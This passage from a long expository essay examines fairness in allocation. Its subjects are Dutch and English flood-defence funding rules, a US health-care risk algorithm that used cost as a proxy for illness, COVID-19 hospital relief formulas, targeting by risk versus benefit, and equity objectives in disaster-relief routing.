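If a flood would do a third as much damage in one area as in another, and dikes cost the same in both, the planner should accept three times the flood probability in the first area. The expected loss, P·V, is then r·K/2.3 in both. Because the model equalises expected losses in euros, people in the area with cheaper property are flooded more often.

The Dutch calculation favours property less than this suggests, because it also puts the same value on every person. Planners counted €6.7 million for each death and €12,500 for each person a flood would affect. The figure for a death is high. In a survey of people in flood-prone areas, the value of preventing a death was about €6 million for floods, compared with €2.5 million for road accidents.

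*Achtergronden bij de normering van de primaire waterkeringen in Nederland* (Slootjes and van der Most, 2016), the background report to the present standards, gives the figures needed to estimate how much these values matter. On average across 207 stretches of dike and dune, a flood in 2011 would have killed 200 people, affected 48,000 and done €4 billion of economic damage. Valuing the deaths and the people affected adds about €1.9 billion, or a third of the total. If making floods ten times less likely costs €65 million, the average, and capital costs 5.5% a year, the simplified formula gives a flood probability of about 1 in 3,800. With median figures (€0.85 billion of damage, 25 deaths, 9,600 people affected and a cost of €50 million), it gives about 1 in 950.

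### What the model recommended

Eijgenraam and colleagues concluded that only three regions needed stricter standards: parts of the area along the Rhine and Meuse, southern Flevoland with its fast-growing city of Almere, and some areas near Rotterdam. Upgrading their defences would cost an estimated €3.7 billion, €7.8 billion less than the committee's plan. Each investment would return at least 5.5% in its first year, while the rest of the committee's programme would return 1% on average. The model's standards were strictest along the rivers, where floodwater would be deeper, rather than on the coast, as under the existing standards.

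The €7.8 billion is a saving relative to the committee's proposal, not to what the country was already spending. The proposal would also have left protection unequal, because making every standard ten times stricter would still leave an area with a 1 in 1,250 standard eight times as exposed as one with a 1 in 10,000 standard.

Eijgenraam and colleagues acknowledge a "massive trade-off between efficiency and equity". Some participants wanted the standards to be based mainly on the risk of death. The researchers replied that their economic standards were more robust than the casualty figures and were the only transparent way to link benefits to costs. The 80% uncertainty range for a typical standard still spanned a factor of five, although the proportions between areas held steady. Their reply only concerns which number planners can calculate more reliably, and it doesn't show that people should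 accept a higher risk because a flood where they live would destroy less.

In 2012 the responsible minister agreed to make the upgrades only in the three regions and asked for a guaranteed minimum level of protection everywhere. Parliament proposed a limit on each person's risk of death.

### A floor under everyone behind a dike

The standards that took effect in 2017 include that limit. ENW, a Dutch network of flood-protection experts, explains that nobody's yearly risk of dying in a flood may exceed 1 in 100,000, where

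risk = flood probability × chance of dying in a flood × (1 − share of people evacuated beforehand).

The dike's maximum allowed flood probability is 1 in 100,000 divided by the last two terms. Small, deep polders (low-lying areas enclosed by dikes) are the most dangerous because they fill quickly.

| Area | Chance of dying in a flood | Highest flood probability, nobody evacuated | Highest flood probability, 90% evacuated |
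|---|---|---|---|
| Small, deep polder | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Large, deep polder | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Shallow polder | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

Planners average the chance of dying over each neighbourhood, and the most dangerous neighbourhood sets the requirement for the whole stretch of dike. House prices and the number of residents don't enter this calculation. The Dutch government confirms in its explanatory memorandum to the law that the limit applies to a place whether or not anyone lives there.

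The floor protects people equally only if they are equally able to leave. If planners expect 90% of residents to get out and a dike just meets the limit, a bedridden person who can't be moved faces a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times the official maximum. The planners used cautious evacuation figures, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. People who live outside the dikes have no guaranteed level of protection.

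For each stretch of dike, planners calculated the flood probability the floor allows and the one the economic model recommends, and adopted the stricter. They then looked for places where that standard was lenient given how many people one flood could kill. They found six, all in the southwest, and moved each to the next stricter class, which cuts the permitted flood probability to about a third. Under this test, a thousand deaths in one disaster count as worse than a thousand in separate floods, so it adds protection where many people live close together. In a few places, regional consultations or national infrastructure, such as the nuclear power station at Borssele, also affected the standard.

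The floor sets the standard for about a third of the stretches, mainly in the southwestern delta. The economic calculation usually sets it along the rivers, on the South Holland coast and in Flevoland. Around Rotterdam and Dordrecht, the floor sets it for some stretches and the calculation for others. The floor generally matters most where a flood would be deadly but would not destroy enough property to justify a strong dike.

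The government aims for every dike to comply by 2050. Nobody behind a dike should then face a risk above 1 in 100,000. Risks in much of the lower river area, Groningen and the southwest previously exceeded that level. Slootjes and van der Most also expect yearly economic losses to fall by a factor of more than 25 and to vary much less between stretches of dike.

### What the floor costs

The cost of the floor is easy to overstate, because reinforcement that reduces the risk of death also prevents damage. The floor adds cost only on stretches where it is stricter than the economic standard, and the added cost is only that of the reinforcement beyond that standard.

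A rough calculation with the median figures above shows how large it can be. If the economic standard is 1 in 1,000 and the floor requires 1 in 3,000, the extra reinforcement costs about €24 million, or €1.3 million a year. It prevents €0.65 million a year in damage and hardship, and saves one life every 60 years. The remaining cost is about €40 million per life saved, six times the value planners used. With economic growth, the extra reinforcement would look better over time, because each flood it prevented would have done more damage.

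If the floor added one such step to a third of the 207 stretches, at average cost, the total would be about €2 billion, spread over decades. The Dutch government and water boards were already spending €1.5 billion a year on flood protection. The €2 billion estimate could be far off, because the floor may require more than one step in some places.

A utilitarian could object that the same €24 million would save more lives elsewhere. At €6.7 million per life, it should save three or four people, while the dike would save fewer than one in its first fifty years. Supporters of the floor can answer that residents cannot build their own dikes, so the state owes each of them some minimum protection. The strength of that answer depends on the cost. ENW's *Advies aan DGWB inzake evaluatie normen primaire waterkeringen* recommends leaving the standards unchanged, with a possible exception for a few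 areas in Limburg where the country would have to invest disproportionately to prevent limited damage.

That advice also notes that higher dike costs would loosen the economic standards. The floor doesn't depend on cost, so it would stay the same. As dikes become more expensive, the floor will set the standard in more places, and the state will pay more to meet it.

### England's count of households

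England has no comparable legal limit on each person's risk. From 2011 until the new rules of 2026, the government used a formula known as partnership funding to set its contribution to each scheme. For every pound of damage that a scheme would spare households, it paid 20 pence in most areas, 30 pence in the second most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods and 45 pence in the most deprived fifth. It paid about 6 pence per pound for most other benefits. Councils, businesses and residents had to find the rest or reduce the scheme's cost.

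The household part of the formula used standard damage figures that depended on flood risk, not on what a house was worth. It would have treated the two streets alike, or favoured the cheaper street if that street was in a deprived area. But it did not help places with few homes. Suppose a scheme costs £1 million, saves each household £15,000 over its lifetime and has no other benefits.

| Place | Households protected | Government pays | Others must find |
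|---|---|---|---|
| Town, most deprived fifth | 200 | £1,000,000 | nothing |
| Town, less deprived | 200 | £600,000 | £400,000 |
| Village, most deprived fifth | 20 | £135,000 | £865,000 |
| Village, less deprived | 20 | £60,000 | £940,000 |

The highest rate is 2.25 times the lowest, so a higher rate can't make up for having a tenth as many homes. Each village household in the less deprived area would need to raise £47,000, compared with £2,000 in the equivalent town. The rates also depended on a neighbourhood's average deprivation, so a poor family in a prosperous village brought its scheme no more funding than its neighbours did.

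According to a paper from North Yorkshire Council, a largely rural authority, schemes for the Rye villages, Kirkbymoorside and the Upper Dales still needed money from the council's flood reserve. All were under the old rules. A council without such a reserve might have had to abandon them. These cases show that rural schemes can be left short of money, but not how often this happens or whether they fared worse than urban schemes with similar benefits.

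### The rules from 2026

The UK government dropped the formula for the investment programme that began in April 2026. In the press release announcing the change, *Deprived communities to get new flood defences faster*, it said that the old system relied on outdated evidence and had failed to support newer methods such as natural flood management. Under the replacement, summarised in the Environment Agency's *New government funding policy* (2025), the government pays the first £3 million of a scheme and 90% of anything above that, and the agency ranks schemes by their ratio of benefits to costs.

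Under these rules, each of the £1 million schemes in the table would qualify for full funding if the agency selected it. The village would no longer have to raise £940,000, which removes the biggest obstacle for small places. But schemes would still have to compete, and places that couldn't raise a local contribution before may now not be selected. The village's scheme would prevent £300,000 of damage, while the town's would prevent £3 million for the same money.

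*A new approach to flood funding*, a summary by the National Farmers' Union (NFU), notes that optional contributions still improve a scheme's chances of selection. A wealthy village could therefore raise its scheme's ranking with a contribution that a poor village couldn't afford.

A reserved share has replaced the deprivation rates. According to Government Business' *£10.5 billion for flood defences*, at least 20% of future investment over ten years will help protect the most deprived communities. A reserved share is a stronger guarantee than a higher rate because it doesn't depend on how highly a scheme ranks, but it redirects money only if these communities would otherwise have received less than 20%. It also guarantees nothing for remote places that are not among the most deprived, and ranking by value within the reserved share would still tend to favour towns.

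The government still measures success by the number of properties protected. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), ministers reported that nearly 62,000 properties had gained better protection over two years, almost 10,000 more than the target. Such a target gives managers another reason to choose a dense estate over scattered farms, even where both would pass the cost-benefit test.

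### Counting a poorer person's pound for more

Economists have a way to correct for wealth within cost-benefit analysis. Distributional weights count a pound of benefit for more when it goes to a poorer person, on the grounds that an extra pound matters more to someone who has few. The usual formula is

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η,

where the reference is typically the national median. The exponent η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. It does for income what α did for shares of water in the earlier example. At η = 0 every pound counts the same. At η = 1, a loss counts in proportion to the share of income it takes away.

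Suppose households in the more expensive street have incomes of £60,000 a year, those in the cheaper street have £20,000, and the median is £35,000. With η = 1.3, a pound of benefit counts as 50 pence in the more expensive street and £2.07 in the cheaper one. If the general public pays for the walls, so that the cost has a weight of one, the ranking of the two streets reverses.

| | Dearer street | Cheaper street |
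|---|---|---|
| Ratio without weights | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ratio with η = 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Ratio with η = 1.3 | 0.74 | 1.03 |

The result is sensitive to η. When η is 1, the two walls have equal weighted benefits because damage and income are both three times as high in the more expensive street, but neither wall is worth building. When η is 1.3, the agency builds only the cheaper street's wall.

The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, gives an η of 1.3. In the United States, the November 2023 version of Circular A-94, the guidance on cost-benefit analysis for federal programmes, let agencies apply such weights with an η of 1.4. On 8 April 2025, the director of the White House budget office revoked that version and reinstated the one from 1992, which has no such formula (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

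Weights correct for income but not for distance or density. If the cheaper street had ten homes instead of twenty, its weighted ratio at η = 1.3 would fall to 0.52, and the agency would again leave it without a wall. A limit on each person's risk, as in the Netherlands, protects such a street whatever its ratio. Applying the weights also requires knowing who benefits. If the cheaper street's residents are tenants, their landlord, who may be rich, may receive much of the benefit through lower repair bills and higher rents.

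Many economists object that the government should choose projects by unweighted value and help poorer people through taxes and cash benefits. In the example, the wall for the cheaper street costs £400,000 and prevents £200,000 of damage, which is £10,000 per household. For the same money the government could give each household £20,000, and most would presumably prefer the cash. Taxation discourages some work and requires administration, but even if a third of the money were lost as a result, each household would still receive about £13,300.

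The usual reply is that the cash rarely arrives. A flood agency can pay for walls but can't send cheques, so when it decides not to protect a street of cheaper homes, the residents get neither. The tax authority knows their incomes but doesn't adjust their payments for the missing wall. An economist can answer that this is a reason to create a compensation scheme, not to build a wall that costs more than it saves. Until such a scheme exists, the agency can only protect the street or leave its residents to bear the loss. Cash is also a poor substitute where floods kill, unless residents can use it to move somewhere safer.

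## Care programmes that used spending to measure illness

Many American health systems have used spending to measure how ill patients are. Money is a much less direct measure of illness than of flood damage, most of which has a price. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used tools of this kind and found that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

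### How a patient got a place

The tool helped health systems fill places on "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments with a family doctor and help in coordinating their care. They are expensive, so few patients get a place. By industry estimates at the time, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year in the United States. At the hospital in the study, selection worked as follows:

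1. The software took in a year of each patient's insurance claims, which recorded age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The developers left out race.
2. From these data it predicted the total cost of the patient's care in the following year. That prediction was the patient's risk score.
3. The hospital ranked patients by score and automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctors background information and asked them to consider enrolment.

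Health systems wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need. The developers then assumed that the patients with the highest future costs were the ones with the greatest need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this second assumption.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All of them had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the results. The researchers had each patient's score, claims and medical records, so they could compare the score with the patient's health in the year it was meant to predict.

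At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more signs of kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Earlier research on diabetes suggests that the gap in long-term blood sugar corresponds to a 30% difference in death rates. If the number of conditions is a fair measure of need, a planner who knowingly chose this cut-off would be giving a Black patient's need about four-fifths as much weight as a White patient's.

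The programme enrolled too few Black patients given how sick they were, but an audit that compared only their shares of records and enrolment would have missed this. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the records and 19.2% of the people enrolled. They were also considerably sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients, so a programme for the sickest should have enrolled even more of them.

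Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many more Black patients would be selected if selection were based on illness. They replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure comes from the exchanges, not from a better algorithm. The exchanges relied on knowing how many conditions each patient had, which a model can only predict. They also only replaced White patients with Black patients, so very sick White patients below the cut-off stayed out. A rule that admitted the sickest patients of any race would probably have produced a lower figure.

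### A correct forecast of the wrong thing

The score predicted cost accurately for both groups, so an auditor who tested it on cost, the outcome it was built to predict, would have passed it. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The fault lay in using cost to measure illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients. A correct cost forecast can therefore lead to unequal treatment. Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year to treat if a patient gets all the recommended care, and $1,600 if the patient misses a fifth of it. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, a patient who gets full care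 qualifies with four conditions, while a patient who misses a fifth of it needs five, even though both forecasts are exactly right. Better cost data would only make this difference in treatment more consistent.

Leaving out race didn't prevent this, because the software could use other information in the claims to predict which patients would use less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients use less care partly because some live far from a clinic, lack transport or can't get time off from work or child care, problems that are more common among poorer people. Trust and doctors' behaviour probably matter too. In one trial that assigned Black patients to doctors at random, those who saw a Black doctor took up more preventive care. Less was also spent on specialists and planned surgery for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

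These programmes gave extra help to patients who were already getting more care for the same illness, much as the Crossman formula had favoured regions already well supplied with hospitals.

Predicting cost still seemed reasonable, because one aim of the programmes was to save money and insurers already hold complete records of what they pay. The Society of Actuaries compared ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost. But the evidence suggests that care management doesn't lower total spending. It prevents some of the crises that put people in hospital, but increases spending on family doctors and help at home. An insurer interested only in savings would therefore do better to look for patients with avoidable costs.

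### Changing what the model predicts

A model's label is the outcome that developers train it to predict. To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in their labels. They again excluded race, and they tested each model on patients it had not seen. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

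| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. It also reduced the group's share of total spending by about a quarter, so a health system that wanted to find its most expensive patients would do worse with the new label. The group's share of avoidable costs fell only slightly. The model trained on avoidable costs did better than the total-cost model on both avoidable costs and illness, so even the insurer's interest in savings doesn't justify using total cost as the label.

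Doctors made the enrolment decision for most patients and could have corrected the score, but they corrected very little of it. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%. Human review is a weak safeguard when the reviewers see the same ranking and have no separate measure of need.

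Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, with the same kind of data and the same training process. They planned to develop the index further for a later version.

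These results describe a product as it was in the 2010s, and US rules on such tools have since changed. In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. From May 2025, the rule required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule would cover a tool like the one in the study because it used age and sex. But an auditor who examined only the inputs would have missed the tool's fault, which was in the label.

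### Hospital relief shared out by revenue

In 2020 the US government again used money to measure need, this time the need of whole hospitals. Congress had set aside $175 billion to help health providers through the pandemic, and told the health department to use the most efficient payment systems it could. According to CEPR's *Curbing Inequities in the Distribution of Emergency Relief*, the department began in April by dividing $30 billion in proportion to each provider's 2019 payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. It based another $20 billion on net patient revenue, the amount a hospital earns from treating patients. Hospitals didn't have to apply or show that they had lost anything.

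A strong argument for this method was that it was fast, because the department already had the figures. Revenue is also a sensible basis for replacing lost income, since hospitals had cancelled much of their ordinary work and those that earned the most from it had the most to lose. But it is a poor basis for covering the cost of treating COVID-19. Suppose two hospitals have the same number of equally ill patients, but one earned $500 million last year and the other earned $300 million because its patients received fewer treatments. A payment of 2% of revenue gives the first $10 million and the second $6 million, although a wave of infections would cost them the same.

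*Allocation of COVID-19 Relief Funding to Disproportionately Black Counties* (Kakani, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) compared relief funding with need across US counties. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who had worked on the 2019 study, also co-wrote this one. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), counties with the highest proportions of Black residents received $506 per resident, while other counties received $380. But among counties with the same funding, those with more Black residents had more COVID-19 and hospitals in worse financial condition. These gaps were widest where funding per person was highest, according to NBER's *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding*. In the same piece, Mullainathan explains that Black patients typically receive less treatment for a given diagnosis, so the hospitals that serve them earn less.

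Comparing need at equal funding can exaggerate unfairness. Suppose a formula pays each county a high or low amount according to need, but pays a randomly chosen quarter of counties the wrong amount. In one group of counties 80% have high need, and in another 20% do. Among counties that receive the high amount, 92% of the first group have high need, compared with 43% of the second. The formula seems unfair to the first group, although its errors were unrelated to group. The 2019 study is less open to this objection because it also compared patients who were equally ill and found lower spending on those who were Black.

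Other evidence supports the explanation that Kakani and colleagues give. In *Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and Profits*, Himmelstein, Ceasar and Himmelstein (2022) found lower revenues and profits at the tenth of hospitals with the largest share of Black patients than at all others. The department later added money for hospitals with many COVID-19 cases. Fierce Healthcare's *COVID-19 relief fund distribution fell short for hospitals treating Hispanic, underinsured* reports that without this money, hospitals treating a large share of Black residents would have received substantially less than others.

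The later rounds corrected part of the problem. *Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (2021) examined 2,709 hospitals, which had received an average of $25.7 million each by early February 2021. It found that hospitals in communities with a very high share of Black residents received more, as did those that relied heavily on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. However, RevCycleIntelligence reports that revenue still explained about 46% of the variation in funding, and that about a fifth of hospitals received only the revenue-based payments.

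Other groups benefited less from the corrections. *Targeted Provider Relief Funds Allocated to Hospitals Had Some Differences*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), traced about $44 billion of targeted relief to the neighbourhoods each hospital served. Outside rural areas, neighbourhoods with more Black residents received more per person, but those with more Hispanic residents received less, even though Hispanic people were more likely than White people to be hospitalised or die. Poverty made no meaningful difference to funding. Of the money reserved for rural hospitals, neighbourhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents received less.

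Allocating money by the number of COVID-19 patients also favoured some hospitals for reasons other than how badly the virus affected their area. *Association Between COVID-19 Relief Funds and Hospital Characteristics in the US* (Cantor, Qureshi and colleagues, 2021) found that case-based money went to hospitals with more cases, but also to university hospitals that had been wealthier before the pandemic. Critical access hospitals, small and mostly remote, received less. A hospital with few beds can't admit many patients, however badly the virus affects its area.

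The same pattern appears in payments designed to support hospitals with many poor patients. *Structural Racial Disparities in the Allocation of Disproportionate Share Hospital Payments* reports that counties with the largest proportions of Black residents received $52 per resident through Medicaid and $9 through Medicare, compared with $20 and $4 elsewhere. At equal Medicare payments, those counties had about 76 more premature deaths per 100,000 residents and more people without insurance. The caution about comparisons at equal funding applies here too, so the extra deaths are clearer evidence of greater need in these counties than of bias in the formula.

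### The sickest or the most helped

Measuring need by illness instead of cost corrects the developers' assumption that cost reflects need, but not the health systems' assumption that the neediest patients benefit most. Bayley defines need as ability to benefit, and by that definition a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need.

Ranking people by risk can direct help away from those who would benefit most. Sharma and Wilder's 2024 draft of a paper on targeting describes a trial in which a university programme reminded students to renew their financial aid. Students with a middling risk of failing to renew gained more than those at the highest risk. To use invented figures, a reminder might raise the chance of renewal from 95% to 96% for an organised student, from 50% to 60% for an undecided one, and from 5% to 7% for one who has nearly given up on the course. A college that ranks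 students by risk would send its reminders to the student who has nearly given up, although they would help the undecided student five times as much.

Care programmes often select people by risk, partly because risk is easier to predict than benefit. Risk depends only on what happens to a person without help, which old records show. Benefit is the difference between what happens with help and what happens without it, and nobody ever observes both for the same person. Estimating benefit usually requires an experiment in which some people are chosen at random to receive help.

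The published version of *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) used data from five such experiments. Sharma and Wilder trained one model to predict risk and another to predict benefit, used each to select who would get help, and estimated the average gain among the people selected.

| Trial | Help offered | Outcome | Choosing by predicted benefit instead of risk |
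|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor households in India | A large one-off grant | Household spending | No clear difference |
| US job seekers | Job training | Income in 1978 | Higher estimate, but within the margin of error |
| Surgery patients | A licorice solution | Throat pain after four hours | No clear difference |
| People with chronic headaches | Acupuncture | Headache severity after a year | No clear difference |
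| Tennessee kindergartens | Smaller classes | Test scores | Clearly better |

People at higher risk seemed to benefit more in most of the trials, though not in job training, and the estimates were very uncertain. Choosing by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, but the margins of error overlapped in every trial. These results don't show that the neediest benefit most, but they also give planners little reason to switch from choosing by risk to choosing by predicted benefit when their data are as limited as these were.

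To see how much better predictions would help, Sharma and Wilder then gave the benefit model information about what had actually happened to each person, which no real planner would have. Choosing by benefit now produced significantly larger gains than choosing by risk in all five trials. This is partly true by construction, since a ranking based on the outcomes is very unlikely to do worse than one made without them. In a more informative test, they deliberately biased the data by removing the treated people who had gained most and the untreated people who had most needed the treatment. This imitates the bias in ordinary records, where help isn't assigned at random. Choosing by benefit still did at least as well as choosing by risk for a planner who wants the largest total gain.

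They also tested planners who care more about people at high risk. They calculated how many times as much weight a planner would have to give someone at the 75th percentile of risk as someone at the 25th before choosing by risk became the better option. With a tenth of the data removed, the planner had to give at least 26 times as much weight in every trial. With 40% removed, less than twice as much was enough in the job-training trial, and the planner needed no extra weight in the Indian trial. In Tennessee, no weight up to 100 times as much was enough.

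All of these weights assume a far better model than any planner has. With the predictions that were possible in the Indian and throat-pain trials, choosing by risk did at least as well as choosing by estimated benefit, without any extra weight. The 2024 draft concluded that targeting by risk was almost always worse than targeting by estimated benefit, even when the estimates were biased. The published paper limits that claim to cases where planners can estimate benefit reliably, and names poor data as the main obstacle to doing so.

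Ranking by benefit also raises a moral objection that better data wouldn't remove. A care programme does less for patients who can't get to appointments or don't trust the clinic, and these barriers are among the reasons cost understated the needs of Black patients. A model that predicted benefit perfectly could therefore give the same patients low priority. A utilitarian can reply that an unused place helps nobody, and that the programme should offer transport and then measure the benefit again. Sharma and Wilder accept that planners who value helping vulnerable people for its own sake may prefer to target vulnerability directly.

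### Finding out while helping

A service that always helps the people with the highest scores cannot measure how much good it does, because it has no similar people without help to compare them with. A trial that ignores need would provide that comparison, but staff are understandably reluctant to turn away people in serious trouble. Wilder and Welle (2025), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, look for a compromise between helping the neediest and running such a trial. Welle works for the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which spends more than $1 billion a year and regularly uses risk scores to decide who gets help first.

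Their method gives each person a probability p of receiving the service, and holds a lottery. Among all the lotteries that stay within the budget and achieve a chosen level of targeting, it picks the one with the lowest average value of

1/p + 1/(1 − p),

because, if outcomes vary about equally with and without help, this average governs how uncertain the estimate of the service's effect will be. The expression equals 4 when p is 50%, about 11 when p is 90%, and 101 when p is 99%. Raising someone's chance from even to 90% therefore makes them less than three times as costly for the estimate, while near-certainty makes them 25 times as costly. The best lotteries give high-risk people a high chance and low-risk people a low one, with a smooth rise in between. Compared with a strict cut-off, they mostly move places from people just above the line to people just below it.

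Wilder and Welle tested this on the county's records of 9,213 people who had been eligible for housing help and 76,052 people released from jail. For the first group, risk meant the chance of at least four emergency visits in a year, and for the second, the chance of returning to jail within a year. They measured targeting by the share of people heading for a bad outcome who would get help. A lottery could achieve 90% of the best possible targeting while needing about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as a standard trial to measure the average effect. Comparing people just above and just below a strict cut-off, a common way to evaluate a service without a lottery, needed 4 to 10 times as many.

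Requiring similar targeting for Black and White residents added very little to these numbers, but the two groups had similar risk scores in the county's data, and the requirement could add more where scores differ. Wilder and Welle also only simulated the lotteries, and in their main results they assumed that help would cut each person's risk by a tenth. The study therefore shows how many people a county would need to measure an effect, not whether its housing or jail programmes have one. The method takes the county's risk score as given. If that score measured spending instead of illness, the lottery would favour the same people as before, although the county would at least find out whether the programme helped them.

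The lottery still leaves some people worse off, because a person just above the old cut-off was certain of a place and now might not get one. But that person's score may differ from the score of someone just below the cut-off by less than the model's margin of error, and a strict cut-off gives a place to only one of them. A lottery gives them nearly the same chance, which is closer to meeting the equal-need criterion.

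## Delivery networks for relief supplies and parcels

A delivery network determines how long people wait as well as what they receive, because a truck makes its stops one at a time. Even when every place eventually gets its full supply, the order of the stops can leave the same people until last on every trip.

### One truck and three routes

Commercial routing software usually looks for the routes that cost least to drive. In *Models for relief routing*, Huang, Smilowitz and Balcik (2012) contrast this aim, efficiency, with efficacy and equity. Efficacy is the extent to which supplies arrive quickly and in sufficient quantity, and equity is the extent to which all recipients get comparable service.

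An invented example shows how the route depends on the aim. A truck carries enough food for a town of 1,800 people and two hamlets of 100 each. The hamlets are each two hours' drive from the depot and two hours from each other. The town is four hours from the depot and three from each hamlet.

| Objective | Order of stops | Driving, including the return | Average wait per person | Last delivery |
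|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Hamlet, town, hamlet | 10 hours | 5.0 hours | after 8 hours |
| Shortest average wait | Town, hamlet, hamlet | 11 hours | 4.4 hours | after 9 hours |
| Earliest last delivery | Hamlet, hamlet, town | 11 hours | 6.6 hours | after 7 hours |

The cheapest route visits one hamlet on the way out and the other on the way back, so the second hamlet waits eight hours. The route with the shortest average wait goes straight to the town, where most people live. The route with the most even waits reaches both hamlets first. On that route, the second hamlet waits four hours less than on the cheapest route, but 1,800 people in the town wait two hours longer.

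The cheapest route costs the same in either direction. If the agency reversed it on alternate trips, the hamlets would take turns being served last, and over two trips everyone would wait five hours on average. Alternating is fairer, but a program that minimizes only cost would score it the same as always going in one direction.

Faster delivery usually costs more. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya (2011), in *Decision-making tools for distribution networks in disaster relief*, describe research on routes that minimise either the average or the latest arrival time. These routes delivered sooner than the cheapest ones but had a higher total transport cost. Huang and colleagues extended that work by weighting each arrival time by the amount delivered.

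Some agencies might prefer to count tonnes delivered. When truck time is short, that target favours large places near the depot, as the headcount target did with the water trucks. It also favours heavy goods, so a load of bottled water scores higher than a lighter load of medicine.

### When supplies run short

If there isn't enough for everyone, the planner also has to decide how much each place gets. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya found some models that minimise the largest shortfall and the total travel time, and others that minimise the total shortfall and the latest arrival time. The first kind favours equality in how much each place receives, and the second in how soon supplies arrive. Smilowitz and Dolinskaya consider speed more important just after a disaster, when staff may do more good by handing out supplies than by assessing needs, and equality more suitable for long-term aid.

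*A Branch-and-Price Algorithm for Fast and Equitable Last-Mile Relief Aid Distribution* (Mostajabdaveh, Salman and Gutjahr, 2025) presents a method for planning deliveries to shelters when stocks fall short. The method balances efficiency against a measure of inequity in unmet demand, based on the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. Minimizing inequality alone would be dangerous, because if one shelter has 90% of what it needs and another has 60%, a planner could make them equal by throwing away some of the first shelter's supplies.

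For their 2011 report, Smilowitz and Dolinskaya's team interviewed 32 people from 21 organisations involved in relief. Every allocation policy the interviewees described was egalitarian, meaning it aimed to meet an equal amount of need for everyone it targeted. The Sphere Handbook, a set of standards written by hundreds of charities, specifies 2,100 calories per person per day and aid according to need, but it gives no procedure for when there is too little food. Several organisations said fair distribution took a lot of staff time because they had to monitor the population and work with local leaders.

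Academic models are a limited guide to what agencies do. Rodriguez Espindola et al., in *Humanitarian logistics optimization models*, found that only 10% of the articles they reviewed involved practitioners in modelling decisions. The models' objectives also differed greatly from the priorities of practitioners in Mexico.

### The cost of going without

A fifth day without food is worse than a second, but an average wait gives every hour equal weight. *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models* (Holguín-Veras et al., 2013) proposes minimising social cost, the sum of logistics costs, including transport, and deprivation cost. Deprivation cost is the economic value of the suffering caused by lack of a good or service, and it rises faster the longer a person goes without.

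Suppose an agency can deliver food to one place today and another tomorrow. A town's 200 people have gone without food for one day, and a village's 100 people for four days. If the agency counts person-days without food, delaying the town's delivery adds 200 and delaying the village's adds 100, so it delivers to the town first.

Now suppose the deprivation cost of t days without food is $10·t² per person. A second day adds 10·(2² − 1²) = $30 for each person in the town, and a fifth day adds 10·(5² − 4²) = $90 for each person in the village. Delaying the town costs $6,000 and delaying the village costs $9,000, so the village comes first if this order adds less than $3,000 to transport costs.

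The result depends on how steep the curve is. If the cost rose with t^1.5, the town would come first again. It would also come first under the original curve if it had more than 300 people. Social cost is a utilitarian objective, which Holguín-Veras and colleagues present as a way to achieve the greatest good for the greatest number. Minimizing it helps people whom earlier deliveries missed, because their suffering is increasing faster, but doesn't guarantee them equal service.

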